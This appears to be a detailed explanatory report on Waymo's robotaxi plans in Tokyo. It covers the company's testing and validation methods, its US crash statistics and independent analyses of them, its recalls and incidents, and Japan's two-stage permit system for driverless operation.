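Road to Autonomy reported that Panigrahi also said a Tokyo launch could be ready in a few months, which it took to mean July or August. No launch followed, and in September the companies gave 2027 as their target. Either the plan slipped or Panigrahi meant technical readiness rather than opening to passengers. Waymo left the remark out of its own account of the briefing, so it would be unfair to treat it as a missed deadline, but it is a reason for some caution about the company's informal estimates.

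Waymo briefed reporters again on 19 August about its technology and the state of its work in Japan. One of its software specialists presented a "loop of validation" as the key to the system, according to *「Waymo」の自動運転技術のカギは“検証のループ”* by the technology site Keitai Watch (2026).

### The missing Tokyo figures

In its posts about Tokyo from December 2024 to September 2026, Waymo does not say how far its cars have driven there, how often the crew took over or whether the cars were in any crashes. News coverage does not appear to include this information either. In the United States, by contrast, Waymo has to report incidents, and Road to Autonomy cites the resulting government data as support for the company's safety record.

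If 25 cars each drove 100 kilometres a day, 25 days a month, they would have covered about 1.25 million kilometres between April 2025 and December 2026. That is well under 1% of Waymo's American distance, and it includes the months when people did all the driving. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could easily be half or double.

The number of takeovers would be more informative than the distance driven, but only with an explanation of each one, because a crew that takes over at every narrow corner as a precaution would record more takeovers than a crew that lets the system try. Waymo could most usefully publish how many takeovers prevented a likely collision, and whether that number fell as the system gained experience in Tokyo.

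### No sign of a driverless test

As of early December 2026, there is no public report of Waymo running a car in Tokyo with an empty driver's seat. News On Japan noted that the test cars still had drivers on board in mid-September, and 青山 wrote that a Nihon Kotsu safety operator had been present throughout the tests. Waymo was then still working with government ministries to get the necessary permits.

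A secret test on a public road is very unlikely. Somebody would quickly photograph an empty Jaguar driving through Shibuya, and Waymo would have good reason to announce the test first. A test on private land would be much easier to miss, but it would show little about whether the car could handle public streets.

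## How Waymo tests its system before removing the driver

Waymo tests its system on public roads, in simulation and on closed courses. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the same three methods. Waymo's staff then compare the results with the company's own safety criteria and decide whether a car may drive without anyone at the wheel. Waymo has explained this process at length, and outsiders can check its American crash record, which covered 271 million driverless miles by June 2026.

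### From road data to a driving model

Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of manual driving to train its system, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo has no driverless miles in Tokyo, so the Nihon Kotsu crews' manual and supervised driving matters more there.

Recordings of both kinds help train the Waymo Foundation Model, a large AI model with three main parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data to track what is around the car, fast enough for split-second reactions. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles images and text and works more slowly on unusual scenes. A world decoder uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car.

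Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, so a system that looked only for free space might drive past it. The vision-language model can recognize the fire and prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains large "teacher" versions and then smaller "student" versions that imitate them, a technique called distillation. Waymo has to test the student because it does the driving. A student that drives as well as its teacher in ordinary traffic could still have lost some skill that the teacher rarely needed.

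### The check on each decision

Engineers find it hard to tell why a purely end-to-end system made a particular decision. Waymo's model also produces a list of objects and a map of the lanes, which a separate program can check.

Waymo's onboard validation layer is a program that checks every path the AI model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block one that risks a collision, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). If the model proposed pulling out around a parked van when an oncoming car was too close, the validation layer should reject the move. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said a good model isn't enough because even the best ones hallucinate and a car can't start over after a mistake.

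It is not clear how independent this check is. The validation layer itself uses AI, and Waymo says the world decoder produces some of the signals it uses. If the sensor software missed a cyclist, both the proposed path and the check might fail to account for the cyclist. Waymo has not published enough detail to rule this out.

### Simulation and the Critic

The simplest way to simulate traffic is to replay a recording, but the other cars then repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated Waymo does. Suppose the Waymo meets another car on a Tokyo street too narrow for both, and reverses to make room. A replayed car won't respond, but in a closed-loop simulation the other car reacts, so engineers can see whether the two get past each other.

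Waymo generates some of these scenes with its World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments. Engineers can alter the car's route, rearrange the road and other traffic, or describe in words a change such as fog or nightfall (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant. The World Model produces both camera images and lidar data. It can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation, which could be very useful in Japan, where many drivers have dashcams.

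A Tokyo shopping street may be harder to simulate realistically than an elephant, because the simulated pedestrians have to behave as they would in Tokyo. A model that learned mostly from American traffic could make them wait, cross and give way like Americans, and the car would then pass an unrealistic test. Waymo can check for this by comparing simulated encounters with its recordings from Tokyo, but it has not published such a comparison.

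Another AI system, the Critic, reviews driving on the road and in simulation. If a car brakes late for a cyclist, for example, the Critic flags the event. Waymo then generates better responses to the same situation and uses them to train the Driver. Waymo tests the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone, and puts it in cars only after it passes a safety review.

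Waymo writes that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But the Driver, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same Foundation Model. If that model is wrong about some aspect of Japanese traffic, the Driver could make a mistake that the simulator reproduces as normal and the Critic fails to flag. Human review and testing on real streets are the main protection against this, which is a good reason to keep crews in the Tokyo cars for a long time.

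### Closed courses

On a closed course, Waymo can stage dangerous situations with a real car without endangering the public. A simulator can calculate how quickly a car should stop on wet asphalt, but someone has to check the result with a real car. At 40 km/h a car travels 11 metres a second, so brakes that respond a tenth of a second later than in the simulation add 1.1 metres to the stopping distance, which could be enough to hit a pedestrian.

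A closed course is also the sensible place to switch off the main steering or half the computer and see whether the backups work.

### The safety case and the decision to remove the driver

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo's safety case has to show the "absence of unreasonable risk", which is a lower standard than the absence of all risk. The company lists hazards in the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. It sets criteria for each hazard and tests whether a particular version of the system meets them.

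Waymo tests its system partly by comparing it with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. Waymo calls this driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". In a scenario where a child steps out from between parked cars, Waymo can simulate when a NIEON driver would brake and compare that with when its own system would. This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

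Waymo says it decides whether to remove the driver by combining its measurements with expert judgement and a formal governance process. It continues to monitor the cars afterwards to see whether they meet the standards on which it based its approval, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

Waymo has not published the pass marks for Tokyo, so outsiders can't tell how close the system there is to passing. Waymo says its safety case includes an independent analysis of whether its approval process is appropriate.

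### What a new country and a new car require

Waymo has not published a list of the tests it must repeat for Japan or for the bZ4X, so the table is an inference from how the method works.

| Evidence | For Japan | For the bZ4X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maps | New maps of every street served | Existing Tokyo maps should work |
| Driving model | Training on left-hand traffic, local signs and local behaviour | Training or checks for new sensor positions |
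| Simulation | Road users who behave as they do in Tokyo | The car's size, braking, steering and sensor views |
| Closed course | Japanese signals, markings and sirens | Brakes, steering and all backups |
| Operations | Training for crews and emergency services | Doors, charging and recovery after a breakdown |
| Safety case | New evidence for Tokyo | New evidence for the car |

Some differences between driving in Japan and the United States are easy to overlook. Drivers in Japan must normally stop before every railway crossing, even when no train is coming. Most American drivers don't have to, so a system trained in Phoenix would have learned to cross without stopping.

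Testing in Tokyo with the Jaguar first lets Waymo change the country and the car separately, which makes the cause of a problem easier to find. If the bZ4X later handles a corner badly where the Jaguar had no trouble, engineers can start by looking at the new car.

### The American crash record

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and crashes on a safety data page, along with files that let others repeat the analysis. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

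Waymo compares its crashes with police crash records and traffic volumes from the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts every crash regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved, including people outside the Waymo. For both Waymo and the comparison traffic, it counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.

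| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

Waymo shows its own confidence intervals as bars on charts. The intervals here are calculated from the crash counts with a standard (Poisson) method that takes the human crash rate as exact. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it says it avoided.

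About a third of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for "any injury" to allow for them. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is still large.

Waymo does best at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. It does less well in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes. It had 88 of these, and human drivers would have had 169.

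The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the distance, and divides the crashes into 11 types. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo uses the same methods for its current figures, but not all the newer data have been peer-reviewed.

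### "Over 15 times" and "up to 20x"

In September 2026, Tekedra Mawakana said Waymo had been "demonstrated to be over 15 times safer than human drivers". Six weeks later, in the Toyota announcement, Dmitri Dolgov said "up to 20x safer". Neither explained the calculation, but both figures match the serious-injury results on Waymo's safety page.

With data through March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance, a difference of 47. That implies 3 crashes where about 50 would be expected, or 17 times fewer. With data through June, there were still 3 crashes, but the longer distance had raised the expected number to 58, or 19 times fewer. Waymo probably updated its page between the two statements.

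The increase therefore doesn't show that the cars became safer between September and October. One more serious crash would have lowered the ratio to about 14. The 95% interval for the June figures runs from roughly 7 times fewer to more than 90 times fewer, so "20x" is much less precise than it sounds.

The number is also sensitive to missing records. Waymo counts a crash as serious when a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. One or two missing cases could substantially change a total of 3, though they would hardly affect a total of 183.

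Dolgov limited his claim to serious injuries and to the areas where Waymo operates. Mawakana's statement had no such limits, and readers in Tokyo could easily have taken it to cover all crashes. For crashes with any injury, Waymo's own data give a ratio of between 5 and 6. It would be fair to say that Waymo's cars in five American areas have had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and that the reduction in serious-injury crashes is probably even larger.

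### Independent analyses

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examines crashes from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial contacts then, whereas human drivers often don't report real crashes. So the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

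Of 736 crashes involving several companies, 22% were judged reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with an approximate 95% interval of 60% to 76% that accounts only for chance in the number of Waymo crashes. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, a reduction very close to Waymo's own figure.

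According to IIHS, Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymos only 40% less often, partly because Waymo has less control over the driver behind.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) noted that differences in what people report to the police may partly explain the San Francisco figure. IIHS compared Waymo's cars with human drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo adjusts its comparisons for its cars' heavier use of busy districts.

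IIHS did its own analysis but used mileage data from Waymo, since no American rule requires companies to publish it. Kusano and colleagues had also already studied most of the same driving. The IIHS study usefully confirms that another method gives a similar answer, but it does not add another 50 million miles of driving data.

The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used an AI model to classify them and found that they often leave out important facts. The structured data listed police involvement in 512 crashes, but 237 of those were classified as unreportable and had descriptions that never mentioned the police. Human readers at IIHS faced the same gaps, and about 16% of the crashes they considered unreportable had involved the police. If the share was the same for driverless Waymos, counting all of these as reportable would reduce the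 68% to roughly 50%. That adjustment is probably too large, because police may come to a minor bump with a robotaxi when they would not come to one between two human drivers.

Jang compared the mix of crash types, not crash rates, and found that collisions while turning across oncoming traffic made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. The result is encouraging for Tokyo, but the American cars were turning left, whereas in Japan this turn is to the right.

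### Objections to the comparison

Jang found that driverless cars had no passengers in 52% of their crashes. Because an empty car can't injure its occupants, this accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in injury severity between driverless and human-driven crashes. Some of Waymo's advantage therefore comes from carrying fewer people.

Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag crashes is 82%, the same as for injury crashes. Empty cars may improve the injury figures somewhat, but they can't explain most of the difference.

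Streetsblog USA objects that average human driving is much too low a standard because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Waymo argues that the average is the right comparison for measuring its effect on today's roads, and that nobody publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers or for taxi drivers. It also cites a comparison of insurance claims that it produced with the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers of recent car models with modern safety features, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

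For Tokyo, the most relevant comparison would be with professional taxi drivers. Waymo's partner Nihon Kotsu must know how far its taxis drive and how often they crash, so it could supply the missing benchmark. Comparing Waymo's cars with taxis on the same streets at the same hours would be more informative than any comparison from Phoenix. Waymo has been moving in this direction in America, with benchmarks by location and time of day, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

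The objection that American results may not apply elsewhere is harder to answer. Waymo says that good results after each launch give it more confidence in the process it will use for the next city. That is reasonable, and results in five areas are better evidence than results in one. But all five have right-hand traffic, unlike Japan, and none has Tokyo's mix of narrow streets and cyclists. Local evidence also takes a long time to build up. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but average human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, with about a 15% chance of having none.

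The data page combines figures from all versions of Waymo's hardware and software. None of the miles come from a bZ4X, and most must come from the fifth-generation Jaguar, because driverless operation with the sixth generation began only in February 2026.

### Recalls, investigations and service failures

Waymo expanded during 2026 despite several recent recalls and federal scrutiny, CBT News reported. In the United States, a recall of a self-driving car may involve only a software update. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars that were at risk of hitting gates and chains across the road.

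The school bus recall is more troubling. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, but Waymo's cars sometimes drove past. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December. Austin's school district said violations had continued after a November software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo says it tests such fixes in simulation before releasing them, so simulation evidently failed to catch something.

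In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation (Teoh et al.). Waymo said its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This applies the NIEON comparison to a real crash. It is a fair test of the braking, but it assumes the human would have been driving at the same speed as the Waymo. A careful local driver might have been going more slowly past a school.

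Other failures barely appear in crash statistics. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stopped at dark traffic signals, blocking streets, and the company suspended its service. Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete, and that a Waymo had blocked an ambulance in Austin in March 2026. Delaying an ambulance can lead to a death even if the robotaxi hits no one. The power cut is particularly relevant to Tokyo, where a large earthquake could put out signals across the city just as emergency vehicles need the roads.

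A car can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still handle school buses badly, so these incidents don't invalidate the crash results. They show that when Waymo says "safer", it means fewer crashes of certain kinds per mile, and that its testing before release has missed some fairly predictable situations.

### Why deaths alone cannot settle the question

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison with human drivers. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's 271 million miles.

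Waymos have been involved in fatal crashes, such as one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. When the expected total is three, counting such a crash against Waymo makes a big difference.

A fleet in Tokyo would have the same problem on a much smaller scale. If its true death rate is *r* per kilometre, the chance of driving *n* kilometres without a death is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so if the fleet drives *n* kilometres without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/n.

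Japan had 2,663 road deaths in 2024, according to *自動運転の実現に向けた警察の取組について*, by the police official 成富 (2025). The slides don't include the distance driven that year, but using their 2003 figure of 793.4 billion vehicle-kilometres as a rough substitute gives one death per 298 million kilometres, or 3.4 per billion.

To bring the upper bound down to that rate, the fleet would have to drive three times 298 million kilometres, or 894 million, without a death. A hundred cars each driving 200 kilometres a day cover 7.3 million kilometres a year, so they would need about 122 years. If the distance driven in Japan in 2024 was 10% lower than in 2003, they would need about 110 years.

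A first year without a death would therefore be almost no evidence that the fleet is safe. A fleet as dangerous as average Japanese traffic would have a 98% chance of getting through the year without one, and a fleet ten times as dangerous would have a 78% chance.

Japan's lower death rate also affects the "20x" claim. The American average is about 7.5 deaths per billion kilometres, roughly twice the Japanese figure, although Japan's headline count includes only deaths within 24 hours of a crash. If serious injuries follow a similar pattern, a Waymo that repeated its American record in Japan would be about 10 times safer than local drivers instead of 20.

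Injuries provide evidence much sooner. Japan had 344,395 road injuries in 2024, or about one per 2.3 million kilometres on the same assumption. The fleet would need 6.9 million injury-free kilometres, or a little over 11 months of driving, to bring the upper bound down to that rate. Even a very safe fleet might have an injury in that time and then need longer.

All this evidence comes only after the driver has left the car, so Waymo cannot use it to decide whether to remove the driver.

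## The permits Japan requires for driverless vehicles

Two authorities must give approval before Waymo can run a car in Tokyo with nobody in the driver's seat. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT, or 国土交通省) first checks the equipment that drives the car, legally called the automated operation device, and sets the conditions in which it may drive. The prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, then decides whether a company may run the car without a driver in specific places at specific times. Charging fares also requires a taxi business licence.

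### Why approving the car is not enough

伊藤 (2022), then head of the National Police Agency's automated driving office, explained the reasoning in *特定自動運行に係る許可制度の創設について*. Some traffic rules are routine, such as stopping at a red light, and MLIT can check whether a machine follows them. Others depend on the situation, such as making way for an ambulance, and a few do not involve controlling the car, such as helping the injured after a crash. Japanese law gave all these duties to the driver. In a driverless car, someone else has to take them on. Inspecting the car cannot show whether that person or company is capable of doing so, so the commission examines the operator.

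Parliament amended the Road Transport Vehicle Act in 2019 to cover automated operation devices. In April 2022 it amended the Road Traffic Act to allow Level 4 automation from 1 April 2023, creating a new category, "specified automated operation", for running a Level 4 car on public roads with no driver. *Autonomous Vehicles*, by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa Partners, explains that this does not legally count as "driving".

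### What MLIT approves

Cars must meet MLIT's safety standards (保安基準) to be used on Japanese roads. MLIT added standards for Level 4 devices in January 2023. The device has to do everything a driver does, from noticing a pedestrian to pressing the brake, but only within set limits on place, speed and weather, called the operational design domain. The applicant proposes these limits, MLIT checks that the device meets the standards within them, and the operator must then by law stay within them.

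The limits can be very strict. According to City-Yuwa Partners, the system in the first Level 3 car sold in Japan may drive only on a divided highway, in or near congestion, below 30 km/h and in good weather.

According to MLIT's guide for applicants, *公道での自動運転の申請に関する手引き* (2024), the procedure depends on whether the maker seeks type approval for a whole model. If it does, a national testing agency examines the car and the maker applies to the minister. Otherwise the application goes to a regional transport bureau, which for Tokyo is the Kanto bureau in Yokohama. Toyota knows type approval well from its ordinary cars, so that route would be a natural choice for the bZ4X. MLIT says it normally takes three months to a year to process an application.

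MLIT stays involved after approval. The car must carry a device that records when the system was driving, and the owner must keep the records for six months. Large wireless software updates to the automated operation device need separate permission. Waymo continually improves its software, so it will have to plan its Tokyo releases around this rule.

### The operating plan

After receiving MLIT's conditions, the operator applies to the public safety commission. The main part of the application is an operating plan. The National Police Agency's *特定自動運行許可に係る申請書等の記載要領* (2024) explains how to write one and gives examples of answers that are too vague.

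| Item | Too vague | What the police want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Route | "From A to B" | The exact route, for example on a map |
| Days and hours | "Daytime" | Identifiable days and times, for example a timetable |
| Passengers or goods | "Goods" | The likely passengers, such as residents or tourists, or the actual products |
| Weather | "No bad weather" | For example, no rain or fog so heavy that the car cannot detect the traffic around it |

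The plan also includes each car's model, registration number, chassis number and dimensions, and any special road equipment the car relies on, such as a buried guide wire. It includes the address of the monitoring room, down to the room number. The operator has to explain how it will train its staff and state how many supervisors and on-site responders it has and where they will wait.

While the automated system is driving, the car must show the words 自動運行中 ("automated operation in progress") at the front and back, on a sign that switches on and off with the system. The operator also needs a procedure for a car that stops on a level crossing, including how to warn the railway and how to get the car off the tracks.

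### How the commission decides

The commission grants a permit if the application passes five tests:

1. The car is capable of specified automated operation.
2. It will operate only within MLIT's conditions.
3. The operator and its staff can be expected to carry out their legal duties smoothly and reliably.
4. The operation is unlikely to obstruct other traffic seriously.
5. Its purpose is to carry people or goods, and it will benefit the convenience or welfare of local residents.

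The commission consults MLIT on the first two. It must also consult the mayors of the municipalities along the route on the fifth, but it makes the decision itself.

A car can fail the fourth test by being too cautious. The police consider whether it would keep making emergency stops, block the road for a long time while waiting for help, or drive more slowly than other people could reasonably be expected to tolerate.

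A permit holder must follow its plan. If the operator or its staff break the law, the commission can issue instructions or revoke the permit. After a crash, the chief of a police station can also suspend the permit provisionally, according to 成富's slides. The suspension applies to the permit, so one crash could presumably stop every car that runs under it. A company that loses a permit cannot get another in any prefecture for five years, so a serious failure in Tokyo could also keep it out of Osaka.

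Most changes to the plan need new permission. The operator can swap one car for another by notifying the commission, but only if the fleet stays the same size. Waymo and its partners would therefore have to apply again as their Tokyo fleet grows, unless their first application covers all the cars they plan to run. Replacing Jaguars with bZ4Xs would also change the plan, since it names the model.

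### The lighter rules for test drives

Waymo has been able to drive in Tokyo since April 2025 without these permits because its cars have had a person at the wheel. According to City-Yuwa Partners, a company needs no permit for such tests, however advanced the system is and wherever it drives, if it meets three conditions. The car must meet the safety standards, the person in the driver's seat must watch the road constantly and step in when necessary, and the car must obey traffic law. The National Police Agency confirmed in May 2026, in a discussion of robot tractors, that it does not require notification either.

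The same rules will apply to the bZ4X, so Toyota and Waymo can begin "initial operations" in 2027, as they promised in October, without a permit for driverless operation.

Since February 2017, Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) has been able to relax the safety standards for test cars that a person controls remotely or that have no ordinary steering wheel or brake pedal. A company running remotely supervised tests also needs a road-use permit from the local police chief.

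| | Person at the wheel | Remotely supervised test | Specified automated operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver | The person in the seat | The person at the remote controls | None |
| Car | Must meet the safety standards | MLIT can relax the standards | MLIT must approve the device and set its conditions |
| Police approval | None | Road-use permit from a police chief | Permit from the public safety commission |
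| MLIT's normal processing time | None | One month for relaxing the standards | Three months to a year |

Waymo would need the commission's permit to run a car around Tokyo with nobody inside and nobody at remote controls, even if it never carried passengers, because Japan has no lighter category for such driving. A purely technical trial would also be hard to reconcile with the fifth test, which assumes that the car carries people or goods.

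### Eiheiji, the first case

In 2023, a path for pedestrians and cyclists in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture, became the first place in Japan with an approved Level 4 service. The path follows an old railway line.

The cars were seven-seat electric carts from Yamaha, three in use and one spare. They followed a magnetic guide wire in the ground for about two kilometres. According to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *Operation of Automated Driving Vehicle with a Level 4 System Approved* (2023), the conditions set a top speed of 12 km/h. They also barred the carts from driving when heavy rain, snow, dense fog or darkness would stop them from detecting pedestrians, when the surface was frozen, or when an emergency vehicle was on the route.

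AIST, a public research institute, handled the vehicle application for a group that included Yamaha and Mitsubishi Electric. MLIT approved the system on 30 March. A local company, Machizukuri ZEN Connect, then applied to the Fukui commission and received its permit on 11 May, 42 days after the vehicle approval. The carts began carrying passengers on 21 May, according to METI's *Automated Driving Mobility Services Configured with a Level 4 System Start* (2023).

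The process took longer than those 52 days suggest. In November 2018, one remote driver was already supervising two vehicles on public roads in the town, and a Level 3 service with nobody on board followed in March 2021. The officials in Fukui were dealing with a system that had already run there for years, on a path with no ordinary car traffic.

Later permits have covered harder roads. 成富 describes the permit for a bus in Hitachi, which runs on 6.1 kilometres of a rapid-transit route at up to 40 km/h. The bus operates between 8 am and 5 pm, with departures listed to the minute and a supervisor on board. The permitted route excludes one junction along the way.

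### What a Tokyo application would contain

Neither Waymo nor its partners have published an application, so the right-hand column below is inferred from the police guide and the September plan for Tokyo. The likely area is the seven wards where Waymo began mapping.

| | Eiheiji, 2023 | Tokyo robotaxi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles | Three carts and a spare | An initial fleet, later around 100 cars |
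| Route | Two kilometres of path | Every street the cars may use, possibly across seven wards |
| Speed | Up to 12 km/h | Normal city speeds |
| Hours | Daylight | Probably day and night |
| Weather | No heavy rain, snow or dense fog | Exact limits for rain, fog and snow |
| Other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists | All kinds of traffic |
| Mayors to consult | One | Up to seven |

The requirement to benefit residents should be the easiest to meet. The police accept a copy of an application for a passenger transport licence as evidence, and a taxi service needs that licence anyway.

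Showing that the cars will not obstruct traffic will be much harder. The police guide's two sample answers are that only automated vehicles can use the road and that traffic is so light that a stopped car would not get in the way, but neither is true of Shibuya. The applicant would have to show how often its cars get stuck, how long they stay stuck and how quickly staff can reach them. The Tokyo police would have good reason to ask about the San Francisco power cut, when stopped Waymos blocked streets.

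Staffing also has to match the area. The police check how long a responder would take to get from base to any point on the route. On Eiheiji's path, that takes minutes. To cover seven wards, the operator would probably need several bases. A trip to Yokohama would also need a permit from the commission in neighboring Kanagawa Prefecture.

### A taxi has no fixed route

The Road Traffic Act requires applicants to state "the route" (経路) of a specified automated operation. A bus has a fixed route, but a taxi's depends on the passenger's destination. The designers of the system mostly had buses and carts in mind. They first aimed for remotely monitored services in limited areas, and the diagram that 伊藤 used to explain the permit in 2022 shows a bus.

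For MLIT's approval, an applicant with a fixed route identifies each dangerous spot and explains what it will do about it. The measure can be outside the car, such as a guardrail that stops people from stepping off the pavement. A taxi company cannot put up guardrails across central Tokyo, so its cars have to handle whatever they meet. In *審査に必要な手続の透明性・公平性を確保するための取組* (2024), a plan for clearer and faster reviews, MLIT accepted that robotaxis with no fixed area need a different assessment and said applicants could use a method from draft international guidelines. METI has also worked on scenario-based assessment, with a set of 58 basic traffic situations, and added situations with blind spots in fiscal 2025.

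The police do not appear to have published an equivalent answer for the operating permit, and their 2024 guide has no special rule for taxis. The government's deployment guide, *自動運転移動サービス社会実装・事業化の手引き* (2025), lists taxis as services that operate within an area, alongside buses with fixed routes. So officials plainly expect robotaxis to use the permit system, but they have not said publicly how a taxi company should fill in the route.

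The simplest solution would be to submit a map of every street the cars may use, and let each car choose its route among them. The hours could be "24 hours a day, every day". This seems compatible with the police guide, which gives a map and a timetable only as examples of how to be specific. But the Tokyo commission could read the guide differently and ask for more. Adding streets would also require changing the plan, and a car that met roadworks could detour only along streets already on the map.

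The word "route" in the Act seems unlikely to stop robotaxis altogether. The government has been planning for them since at least 2024 and could have amended the Act by now if it saw the wording as a serious obstacle.

### Obeying the law exactly

Automated cars in Japan must obey the same traffic rules as everyone else, and MLIT wrote this into its safety guidelines in September 2025. Human drivers often don't follow these rules strictly, and other drivers expect that.

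At a government meeting in May 2026, Tier IV, a Japanese self-driving company, described a place where it said following traffic law could cause accidents (規制改革推進会議, *地域活性化・人手不足対応ワーキング・グループ（第10回）議事録*, 2026). Near the station in Shiojiri, a driver has to turn left and then almost immediately right. The law requires vehicles to keep to the left edge of the road while turning left, so Tier IV's vehicle does that and then has to change lanes twice to reach the right-turn lane. Local drivers cut straight across to the second lane, so the vehicle surprises those around it.

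Waymo could have the same difficulty. Its system learns partly from Nihon Kotsu's drivers, who presumably take some corners the way other drivers do, but its software checks each move against traffic law.

The police opened a consultation scheme for developers in October 2025, and companies had submitted about 80 cases by the time of the meeting. One developer asked whether a car could drive over the striped area before a right-turn lane when the queue was long. The police said it could, because the stripes guide traffic and do not forbid entry. Such answers are useful, but consultation cannot change the law where it does require an awkward manoeuvre.

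The police also cite a broader standard from a 2024 UN document that requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver (National Police Agency, 2026). Waymo uses a similar benchmark, an attentive, unimpaired driver, so it should be able to reuse some of its existing evidence.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The two-approval system seems to have stayed the same. City-Yuwa Partners in December 2025 treated the 2022 amendment as the latest major change to the Road Traffic Act. *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (デジタル社会推進会議, 2026), a July 2026 review of the whole field by a government council on digital policy, lists no amendment to the permit rules in either Act. The council was still considering a law that would let Japan's transport safety board investigate crashes involving automated cars.

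The bigger change is in the technical standards. In June 2026 the UN forum on vehicle regulations agreed an international standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, including those on ordinary roads, 国土交通省 (2026) announced. An earlier standard, from 2020, covered only Level 3 on motorways and similar roads. The new one has three parts:

- **The car** must follow traffic rules, avoid collisions and stop safely after a fault.
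- **The manufacturer** must have an organisation and internal processes that keep the system safe.
- **Monitoring** must continue after the cars are on the road, so that the manufacturer finds and fixes problems.

MLIT expects the standard to take effect around January 2027, at the start of the year in which Toyota and Waymo plan to begin testing the bZ4X. The second part could be complicated because the two companies will have to agree on who is responsible for what. Later, the standard may help with the plan to take the car to Britain, since the same UN forum deals with countries recognising each other's vehicle approvals.

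### How long the reviews take

Reviews and paperwork for Level 4 services had been taking about 11 months, according to MLIT's 2024 plan, which set a target of two months. Officials planned to meet the target by putting more of the process online, sharing earlier decisions between regions and letting repeat applicants leave out what they had already submitted.

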